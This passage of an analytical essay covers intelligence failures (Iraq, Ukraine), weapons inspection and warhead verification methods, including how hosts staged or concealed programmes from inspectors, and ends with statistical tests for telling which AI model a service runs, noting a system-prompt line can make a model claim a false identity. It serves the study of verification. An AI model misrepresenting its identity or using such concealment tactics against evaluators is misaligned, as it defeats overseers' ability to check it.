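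The tubes' exact match with a rocket tube should have counted for much more than the fact that they could work in a centrifuge. Iraq would naturally have ordered tubes of that size to make rockets. If it had wanted centrifuges, the match would have been a remarkable coincidence unless Iraq had chosen a rocket tube as a disguise, which was possible but needed its own evidence.

The biological judgement came largely from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. He supplied almost all the agencies' information about the mobile plants, and he had made it up. His information reached them through a foreign intelligence service, and the WMD Commission found that no American intelligence officer had met him when the agencies wrote the estimate. Several intelligence professionals had already raised serious concerns about him, but CIA analysts trusted his story, partly because it agreed with what they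 already believed.

The agencies had also badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and they were determined not to repeat the mistake. The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable for them to start by assuming that Iraq was probably hiding something. But over time, analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

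### Russia, 2022

In late 2021, American and British intelligence warned correctly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many experts then expected Ukraine to lose within weeks. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong*, point out that these experts included prominent analysts at the most influential Western research organisations. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, and by the end of March Russian forces were retreating from Kyiv.

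The experts had figures that gave Russia 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and similar advantages in tanks and guns. In a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's longer report, *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), the historian Hew Strachan traces the error partly to *The Military Balance*, an annual count of every country's troops and equipment. He thinks it is a reasonable place to start, but that its exactness led analysts to neglect morale and will, which they couldn't count.

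The experts also relied on the wrong count. By the end of 2021, press reports put about 175,000 Russian troops near the border. Strachan argues that this was far too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, so better use of the available numbers would have weakened the case for a quick Russian victory. He also notes that British trainers in Ukraine saw its army improving, but officials filed the trainers' reports under defence cooperation, and the reports never reached the people assessing how well Ukraine would fight.

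Strachan also claims that Russia never created a local superiority of three to one, which is doubtful. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022), estimates that Russia outnumbered Ukraine by about 12 to one north of Kyiv, because Ukraine had expected the main attack elsewhere. It also describes a Russian plan so secret that many units had little time to prepare. If this account is right, Russia had the numbers where it most needed them and still failed. This strengthens the wider argument against judging an army by its size, but it also means that some of the failure came from a bad plan that few outsiders could have known about.

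### The errors that recur

In Iraq, analysts came to hold a belief that no finding could contradict. Signs of weapons confirmed that the programme existed, and a lack of signs confirmed that Iraq was hiding it. Probability theory rules this out. An analyst's belief before a search has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

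P(weapons) = P(weapons | found) × P(found) + P(weapons | nothing found) × P(nothing found)

If finding something would make an analyst surer that weapons exist, finding nothing must make them less sure, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that weapons exist, and that a search would have a 30% chance of finding them if they did. One empty search lowers the belief to about 74%, and five independent empty searches lower it to about 40%. If the weapons are hidden so well that each search has only a 5% chance of finding them, five empty searches lower it only to about 76%. With these invented figures, an analyst who respected Iraq's skill at hiding things could fairly keep most of the original belief, but had no reason to become more confident.

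The agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq in 1990. They had not detected a coordinated nuclear programme, so they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. Inspectors later found a large programme that was much closer to success. Both errors came from not asking how likely the search was to find anything. In 1960, when U-2 flights had missed much of the Soviet Union, not seeing launch sites was only moderate evidence that few existed. By September 1961, the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest areas, so not seeing sites was much stronger evidence.

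Obstruction differs from an empty search because it is something the other side does. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors was evidence that he had something to protect. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that he also wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons, which would explain much of his behaviour. Likewise, an AI company that refuses an evaluator access may be hiding an undeclared model, or it may be protecting trade secrets or customers' data.

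Analysts also counted several reports from one source as if they were separate. The WMD Commission found that the president's daily intelligence brief, with its striking headlines and repeated items on Iraqi weapons, gave an impression of many confirming reports when there were very few sources. Suppose a report is three times as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 50% belief to about 96%. If all three come from one defector, the odds only triple, and the belief should rise to 75%.

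A related mistake is to build an estimate on earlier estimates and forget how uncertain they were. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "layering" in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). If an argument has three steps, and each is 80% likely if the previous ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. In the missile estimates, analysts reasoned from tests to deployment, then to factory output, then to launchers. In August 1959, a panel of outside engineers noticed that the Soviet Union had carried out only 25 tests when they had expected 30 to 40, and correctly concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The panel still expected a force of up to 400 to 500 missiles, and its work shaped the next three national estimates.

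Even when analysts recorded their doubts, these often didn't reach the people making decisions. The agencies gave only "moderate confidence" to their judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but that rating did not convey how little evidence supported the judgement. Serious new doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies after October 2002, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. Because the agencies had no system for recalling bad reports, Powell also used one from another source whom they had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

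The official British review under Lord Butler found that the Secret Intelligence Service had also relied too much on questionable human sources and had not checked them properly (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The government's public dossier of September 2002 then left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. According to RFE/RL (2004), Butler said readers may have believed there was "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case". He singled out the claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes, which he thought should not have appeared in that form.

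After the Butler review, the committee that writes Britain's intelligence assessments began putting a box on the front page that lists the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to an official's evidence to a later inquiry, recorded in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. This makes it harder for ministers to read the conclusion and miss the caveat, but they don't have to repeat the caveat in public.

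In Ukraine, analysts mistook equipment for competence. Strachan recommends giving more weight to will and morale, but that is much easier to recommend after a war than to do before one. In the summer of 2021, American officials overestimated the Afghan army's will to fight, expecting it to hold out much longer than it did, and only months later they underestimated Ukraine's. Judging competence by past performance can mislead as much as counting tanks if an army has since changed. In 1973, many Israeli officers remembered how easily they had beaten Egypt in 1967, and so underrated Egyptian infantry who had since trained hard with new anti-tank missiles.

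### Could they have known?

All of these diagnoses come from people who already knew the answer. Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic warning about hindsight in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of the 1941 Japanese attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and after the attack it was plain that some of these had pointed to it. At the time, they were mixed with many other reports that pointed to Southeast Asia, the Soviet Union or sabotage. Wohlstetter called the useful reports signals and the rest noise, and argued that a signal becomes clear only after the event.

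Her account fits Israel fairly well. The exercises and false alarms were noise, and the troops massed on the canal looked like another exercise or false alarm. It fits Iraq and the missile gap less well, because in both cases analysts had few true signals to pick out. Their main problem was that they treated thin evidence as solid.

One way to check for hindsight is to ask whether anyone with the same evidence reached a better answer at the time. Siman-Tov did in 1973. In 2002, centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau was not convinced that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Criticism of the tubes assessment is hard to dismiss as hindsight because the specialists who knew most about centrifuges gave the right reasons before the war.

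The Army and Navy are weaker examples. In 1960, they projected 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). This was closer than the CIA's 150 or the Air Force's 200, but more than ten times too high. Both services also competed with the Air Force for money and had reason to prefer a low figure. When agencies disagree, one will usually turn out to be nearest, and that alone doesn't show that it reasoned better.

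Richard Betts doubts that any reform could remove such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, that leaders often ignore good warnings, and that each remedy has drawbacks. An agency that warns of war on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and after enough of these, leaders stop listening. Something close to this happened in Israel between the spring and autumn of 1973. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after the 1973 war, and the unit still existed when Hamas took Israel by surprise in October 2023.

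Betts's argument is convincing for surprise attacks, where the attacker can change the date or call the attack off. It is a weaker excuse for the error about the tubes, which analysts could have measured against the declared rockets. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), in the National Interest, similarly defends the experts on Ukraine by arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. They are, but that is also a reason for experts to say they don't know. Cohen and O'Brien object to the experts' certainty as much as to their error.

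Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had reviewed earlier failures for the CIA, reached a similar view of Iraq in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He argued that the belief in Iraqi weapons was the most plausible reading of the evidence. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied about his programmes, and was enduring ruinous sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by cooperating. Better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that the weapons were gone.

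The WMD Commission comes closer to this than its harsh language suggests. It accepted that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt or destroy the programmes. It also thought that an estimate based openly on Iraq's past conduct would have been wrong but "far more defensible". It criticised the agencies for adding nearly worthless secret reports that made the case look stronger than it was. The commission and Jervis differ mainly over how much good practice could have achieved. Jervis is more convincing on chemical and biological weapons, where no available evidence clearly showed that the stocks were gone. The nuclear case, however, rested mainly on the tubes, and without them the agencies had much less reason to think that Iraq had restarted its programme.

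The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, and the analysts it interviewed agreed. But the Commission added that they worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. Analysts cannot always report this kind of influence reliably, because someone who shares the prevailing view may never notice any pressure to hold it.

### What the successes would add

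Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so historians know much more about analysts' failures than about their successes. This makes it hard to tell which habits cause failure. If analysts had interpreted new reports through a strong prior belief in nine out of ten failures, but also in eight out of ten successes, the habit would barely distinguish the two. Jervis criticised the Iraq inquiries for neglecting this kind of comparison.

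The four cases include some successes. In September 1961, the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles aimed mostly at Europe. This was almost the same as their previous figure, and new evidence strongly supported it, so the same agencies had been estimating one kind of missile much better than another. The 2002 estimate was right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. The WMD Commission also judged that the agencies had correctly assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes, and it credited new collection methods that had penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The agencies had good sources inside Libya's supply chain but almost none in Iraq, which may explain more of the difference between the two assessments than any habit of reasoning does.

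Some successes are hard to recognise. If a warning leads a government to mobilise and the enemy then calls off its attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 may have been such a success, though historians still disagree. Marwan had warned of an attack at about that time, and Sadat may have postponed it.

Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian forecasts from a full run of reports, including the routine ones, and the analysts' usual fault was too little confidence. An agency that studied only Iraq would tell its analysts to hedge more, which would have made most of the Canadian forecasts worse. However, few of those forecasts concerned the hidden capabilities of a government trying to deceive the analysts.

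## How do weapons inspectors work when the host controls what they see?

Weapons inspectors enter with the permission of the state they inspect, under a treaty, a ceasefire or a political deal, whereas intelligence analysts usually study a weapons programme without its owner's consent. Inspectors work among people who may want to hide something. The inspected state, which inspectors call the host, owns the buildings, employs the witnesses and often decides what inspectors see first.

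### What inspection adds to intelligence

Most inspection systems start with a declaration, in which the host lists what it has and where. Without one, American analysts in 1960 had to guess how many Soviet launch sites to look for. A declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to test, and a host that lies in it has to keep its later documents, accounts and interviews consistent with the lie.

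Inspectors can also collect physical samples. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths, and laboratories analysed the particles. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so the laboratories could estimate when it had been separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years.

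Seals and repeat visits help inspectors keep their findings up to date. Once they have counted a store of uranium and sealed it, they only need to check the seal next time. In December 2002, after four years with very limited access to Iraq, the IAEA found its seals on the remaining uranium intact and the inventory unchanged since the previous January. This check is reliable only if the seal is hard to tamper with unnoticed. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), which takes the viewpoint of people who test security devices for weaknesses, describes nuclear safeguards measures that look secure but would hardly slow down a determined cheat.

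Treaties can also require the host to make itself easier to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives examples such as making regulated weapons easy to tell apart, opening roofs so that satellites can see missiles, and limiting where certain equipment may be. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned both sides from encrypting telemetry from their missile tests.

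### Choosing the sample

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so they take a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the declared items are false, and the inspectors pick *n* items at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of being genuine, so all *n* are genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one false item is therefore:

P(at least one false item found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

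If 5% of the items are false, 20 random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It takes 59 checks to reach 95%. The size of a large stock hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for 10,000 items as for a million. In a small stock, inspectors have a better chance than the formula gives because they never check the same item twice. With five false items among 100, 45 checks are enough for 95%.

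Sampling is much better at catching widespread cheating than at finding a single hidden item. If one item in 1,000 is false, inspectors have to check 950 for a 95% chance of finding it. Imperfect tests also make detection less likely. If 5% of the items are false, 20 checks with a perfect test have a 64% chance of catching at least one, but that falls to 40% if the test recognises a false item only half the time.

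The formula holds only if the inspectors choose the items at random. A host that picks the sample will offer genuine items, and all 59 will pass whether 5% of the stock is false or 50%. Advance notice also makes fraud harder to detect. If the host can replace half the false items before the inspectors reach them, *f* drops from 5% to 2.5%, and 59 checks catch the fraud 78% of the time instead of 95%. Inspectors can't select an item that the host left off the list.

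### Iraq's declared and undeclared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that all the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was there. But Iraq was running a large undeclared weapons programme, partly in buildings at the same centre that the inspectors did not enter. Their job was to account for declared material, one facility at a time. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the discovery of the Iraqi programme exposed the flaw in that approach.

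After the war, the UN Security Council ordered the IAEA to find and dismantle the whole programme. IAEA inspectors could now go almost anywhere in Iraq, and one of them told PNNL, an American government laboratory, that these were "dream conditions for verification". But they still needed to know where to look. According to an IAEA account of the early inspections, the first leads came from national intelligence services, which passed on edited versions of what they knew. These leads suggested a hidden programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

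In June 1991, inspectors waiting outside a military base near Falluja saw lorries driving away with large pieces of equipment. They photographed the lorries while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. Most Western experts had considered calutrons obsolete. The following month, Iraq admitted that it had calutrons.

Iraq continued to admit mainly what the inspectors could already prove. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it denied any work on weapons design until October 1991. It released much more information only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, fled the country in August 1995.

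One of the 1995 disclosures was that Iraq, after invading Kuwait in 1990, had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. Bombing stopped the work in January. The IAEA called the plan a blatant violation that inspectors could readily have detected. That is probably right, but they could have detected it only on their next visit, and a host working quickly can make a lot of progress between visits.

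By the time the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, they had removed all the material Iraq could have used in a weapon and destroyed or disabled its means of making more. The IAEA concluded that Iraq had come close to enriching uranium successfully but had made no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, and still faced serious problems in building a bomb. Despite their wide powers, the inspectors remained unsure how far Iraq had got with its weapon design and its centrifuges, how much foreign help it had received, and whether it had given up for good, because documents were missing.

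Inspectors returned in November 2002, a month after the American agencies had judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Within two months, they had made 139 inspections at 106 sites, including eight where other governments suspected nuclear work. They found no sign of it at any of the eight. At most of the sites chosen because of new construction or changes since 1998, the equipment had decayed so badly that nuclear work would have needed major renovation. This was better evidence of whether Iraq had an active programme than anything in the agencies' October estimate, because an active programme would have needed working equipment somewhere. It didn't rule out a site that nobody had thought of, and the IAEA told the Security Council that the main open question was still whether Iraq's declaration was complete.

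### What the Additional Protocol changed

Few states would accept the conditions imposed on Iraq after it lost a war. In theory, the IAEA can demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place elsewhere. Robert Kelley, who took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has in practice lost this right by not using it, apart from minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helps to explain the agency's reluctance. Kelley says the IAEA prefers informal "transparency visits", which avoid a confrontation but depend on the host's goodwill.

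The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, made wider access more routine. States that sign it have to declare their nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if already there for another inspection. They can also take swabs at undeclared locations to resolve a question. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the other buildings.

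The protocol is voluntary, however, and doesn't allow inspectors to search a country at will. They need a reason to suspect a particular place, which may come from satellite images, trade records or another government's intelligence. Inspection therefore doesn't replace intelligence work for undeclared activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the checking of a future AI treaty, with one set of methods to confirm declared uses of large computing centres and another to find undeclared ones.

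Even a cooperative host can leave inspectors without enough evidence. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, and invited the IAEA to confirm that they were gone. It had already dismantled the seven devices and destroyed most of the records. The IAEA's accountants could trace the uranium, but it was much harder to confirm what had happened to the weapons. Only a few people had the expertise to try. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

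### The Soviet biological sites, 1991

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge secret programme run by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Under pressure from London and Washington, the Soviet government let a British and American team visit four of its sites in January 1991.

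The hosts had over a year to prepare. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, helped to organise the concealment. His memoir *Biohazard* (1999) describes staff removing or disguising equipment, and hosts using up the visitors' time with speeches and long meals. A biological site is much easier to clean than a nuclear one because steam and disinfectant kill the microbes. The same fermenters can also be used to make either a vaccine or a weapon.

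Even after the cleaning, the hosts had a lot to explain. The British microbiologist David Kelly, a member of the team, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming quarantine rules applied, and tried to stop them looking closely at a chamber for testing explosions. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that milling machines, which could have ground dried bacteria into a fine powder, were for salt.

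The preparations failed to persuade the visitors, who left more suspicious than they had arrived. The hosts couldn't move the explosion chamber out of the building, and such a chamber is much more likely to be found at a weapons laboratory than at a vaccine institute. The team also knew from Pasechnik which rooms and machines to ask about. Without a defector's account, it might well have accepted the story about the salt. But the preparations did prevent the visitors from getting proof, and the Soviet government kept denying the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

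Alibek helped arrange the staging of these visits, and Kelly was one of the inspectors it was meant to fool. Alibek has been accused of exaggerating other parts of his story, but the two men largely agree about the staging.

### Watching the factory gate

The 1987 INF Treaty handled the host's control over timing differently. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union could keep building the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked very similar to the SS-20's. The factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 now assembled the SS-25. Inspectors who visited only occasionally could not have been sure what had left the factory the week before.

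For 13 years from July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched its exits day and night, while a Soviet team did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could measure and look inside any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk they also X-rayed part of each missile canister to check the size of the second stage, and up to eight times a year they could have a canister of their choice opened.

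Away from the factory, inspectors needed another way to tell whether a canister at a missile base held an SS-25 or a banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a neutron detector that experts developed to do this. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could distinguish without opening the canister.

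Gate monitoring at Votkinsk worked because the missiles were large, left by road or rail, and came from a factory that both sides already knew about. It largely removed the problems of sampling and advance notice, since inspectors checked every large vehicle as it left. But inspectors at the gate couldn't detect missiles elsewhere, such as the SS-23s, another banned type, that East Germany revealed it had in 1990. The Soviet Union had given East Germany those missiles before signing the treaty and hadn't mentioned them.

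### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside it

*Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that, under their treaties, the United States and Russia have mostly counted missiles and bombers and inferred the number of warheads from them. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would need to confirm that the object in a closed container was a real warhead. Otherwise, a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the real ones. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet verifiably confirmed the dismantling of its warheads under an arms control agreement with another state.

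Any good measurement of a warhead also reveals how it works. In 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads on a ship in the Black Sea. Their publications are probably still the most precise public information about the construction of a real nuclear weapon, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026). Governments worry that such details could help other countries build bombs, or help a rival find weaknesses in their own weapons.

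In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few unclassified properties that a warhead should have, and an instrument reports only whether the object has them. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a system that checked for plutonium, a minimum mass of it, and a suitable mix of isotopes. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that a host who knows the thresholds knows exactly which fakes will pass. A large enough lump of plutonium with the right isotopes would pass all three tests, even with no bomb around it.

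The template method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An instrument records a fingerprint from each and checks whether they match. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system whose fingerprint is only 16 numbers, each the strength of the gamma rays in one band of energies. Its predecessor has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores in their containers at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas since 1994. The template method is much harder to cheat than attribute checks, but someone has to establish that the reference warhead is genuine.

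### Who can trust the instrument?

Both methods have usually relied on an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the secret measurement, analyses it automatically and shows only a green or red light. The host has to check that the machine doesn't leak or store secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspector has to check that the green light reflects a real measurement, which is called authentication. These checks conflict because the machine usually stays with the host, which could tamper with it, but the host can't let the inspector take it apart after it has measured a warhead, since the secrets may still be inside.

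Modern electronics make both checks harder, because a chip contains millions of parts too small for an X-ray to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital chips, using about 500 ordinary components such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal.

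Their instrument fires a pulse of neutrons at the object and times how long they take to reach a detector about two metres away. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters for bombs, strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies, so when a lot of it is in the way, fewer neutrons arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The circuit counts the neutrons in that window and in a second window where uranium absorbs few of them, and discards the rest. The inspector sees only the two counts. During every measurement, the beam also passes through an extra sheet of enriched uranium whose thickness the inspector doesn't know. The counts can therefore be compared with each other but don't reveal how much uranium the object contains.

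In the test, a plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine warhead and a plate of depleted uranium for the fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched plate and 0.482 for the depleted one, a gap six times the uncertainty. The result was clear, but the test was easy because the plates were at opposite extremes of enrichment and had simple shapes. The team hasn't yet tried plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The result also uses only data from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily.

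Inspectors and hosts can also use random choice to protect themselves against rigged equipment. In one scheme that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies *n* copies of the instrument, and the host takes apart all but two to look for hidden parts. They put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies are both left intact. If the inspector rigged only one of the ten, it would be left intact 20% of the time, so the host would need many more copies to be safe.

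### The zero-knowledge method

*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have since built such proofs for AI models.

Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob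 can't work out that number because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would be only a 1-in-10 chance that Bob left it for last.

The warhead test uses bubbles instead of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Both sides agree on the total that each detector should show, say 1,200 bubbles. The host knows that a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in one detector and 800 in another, so it secretly preloads the first with 700 and the second with 400. Both detectors then reach about 1,200 when placed behind a genuine warhead. Apart from random noise, the inspector sees the same flat pattern that would appear if there were no warhead.

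A cheating host could preload detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector then chooses at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. If the host made one set for the fake, there is a 50% chance that it ends up behind the reference warhead, and the pattern is no longer flat. A cheating host therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds. If the test never misses a mismatch and never rejects an honest item, five passes have a likelihood ratio of 32, which would raise a 50% belief that the warhead is genuine to 97%. In his slides on the method, Glaser (2015) gives 95% confidence after the fifth round.

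An uneven pattern also reveals part of the secret preload, which gives the host an unusual incentive to be honest. After a flat result, the detectors contain nothing secret, so the inspector can examine them freely. This removes much of the conflict between certification and authentication.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested its main steps with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. A pattern of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead, with seven bubble detectors behind it. When they tested an identical pattern, the detector counts varied about as much as expected by chance. When they reversed the pattern, or added or removed one steel cube, the difference was clear.

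The fake that was hardest to detect had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would give a result at least as uneven as this fake's 1.3% of the time. Inspectors who reject any result with a probability below 5% would have caught the fake, but they would also reject one genuine warhead in 20. If they rejected only results below 1%, the fake would have passed. Using more neutrons or repeating the test would ease this trade-off but take longer.

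Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose the host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with nine preloads made for the fakes and one for the reference. The host is certain to escape detection only if the inspector happens to put the genuine preload behind the reference, a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise, it escapes only if the test misses a mismatch. If that happens 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%.

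Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and were less convinced that it would work in practice. They warn that an honest host could leak secrets by accident. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the preload, the edges of its parts show up in the counts. If the neutron source stops early, the preload becomes visible. This is a realistic worry, since the output of the neutron generator that Kowitt and colleagues used varied by more than 15% within a single day. Repeating the test takes almost no time in cryptography, but could take tens of minutes to hours with a warhead.

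Their most serious objection is that the method shows only that the objects match the reference object, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes one answer, in which the inspector picks some of the warheads from deployed missiles. At least some of those should be real, because a country that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defences. If so, and everything matches, everything is real. The assumption is reasonable, but it rests on what is known about the country's behaviour, and no neutron measurement can confirm it. The inspectors would also have to guard the chosen warheads from the moment they left the missiles, or the host could swap them.

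Marleau and colleagues still saw great value in letting the inspector choose at the last minute, and noted that this would work with almost any instrument. Choosing late gives the inspector some control over a test in which the host owns the object, the building and usually the equipment. An AI evaluator who compares a public service with a reference model can likewise choose the questions and when to ask them, but also has to know where the reference model came from.

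## Can a tester tell which AI model is answering?

An outsider checking which model a service is running often has only its answers as evidence. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four open models to identify themselves, and the replies gave the model's family and developer at best. When they asked about a model's size or numerical precision, fewer than 5% of the replies were right. A line in the system prompt was usually enough to make a model claim to be a different one.

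Language models also generate each word partly at random, so the same model will usually answer the same question differently each time. A tester therefore has to collect many answers and test whether they differ from the genuine model's by more than chance would explain.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the service advertises. The null hypothesis is that both give every possible answer with the same probability. The tester fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, usually at 5%, and wants the highest possible power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference.

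To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference model, *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. The kernel *k* measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The formula adds the average similarity within each source's answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sources' answers, so the result is zero if the sources are identical.

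The kernel that worked best simply counts the positions at which two answers agree:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

The term 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ} is 1 if both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) in position *i*, and 0 otherwise. This is called the Hamming kernel, because the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The genuine model returns "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. The probability that two answers match is 0.5 if both come from the genuine model, 0.82 if both come from the service, and 0.5 if one comes from each. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the service also split its answers evenly, the MMD would be zero.

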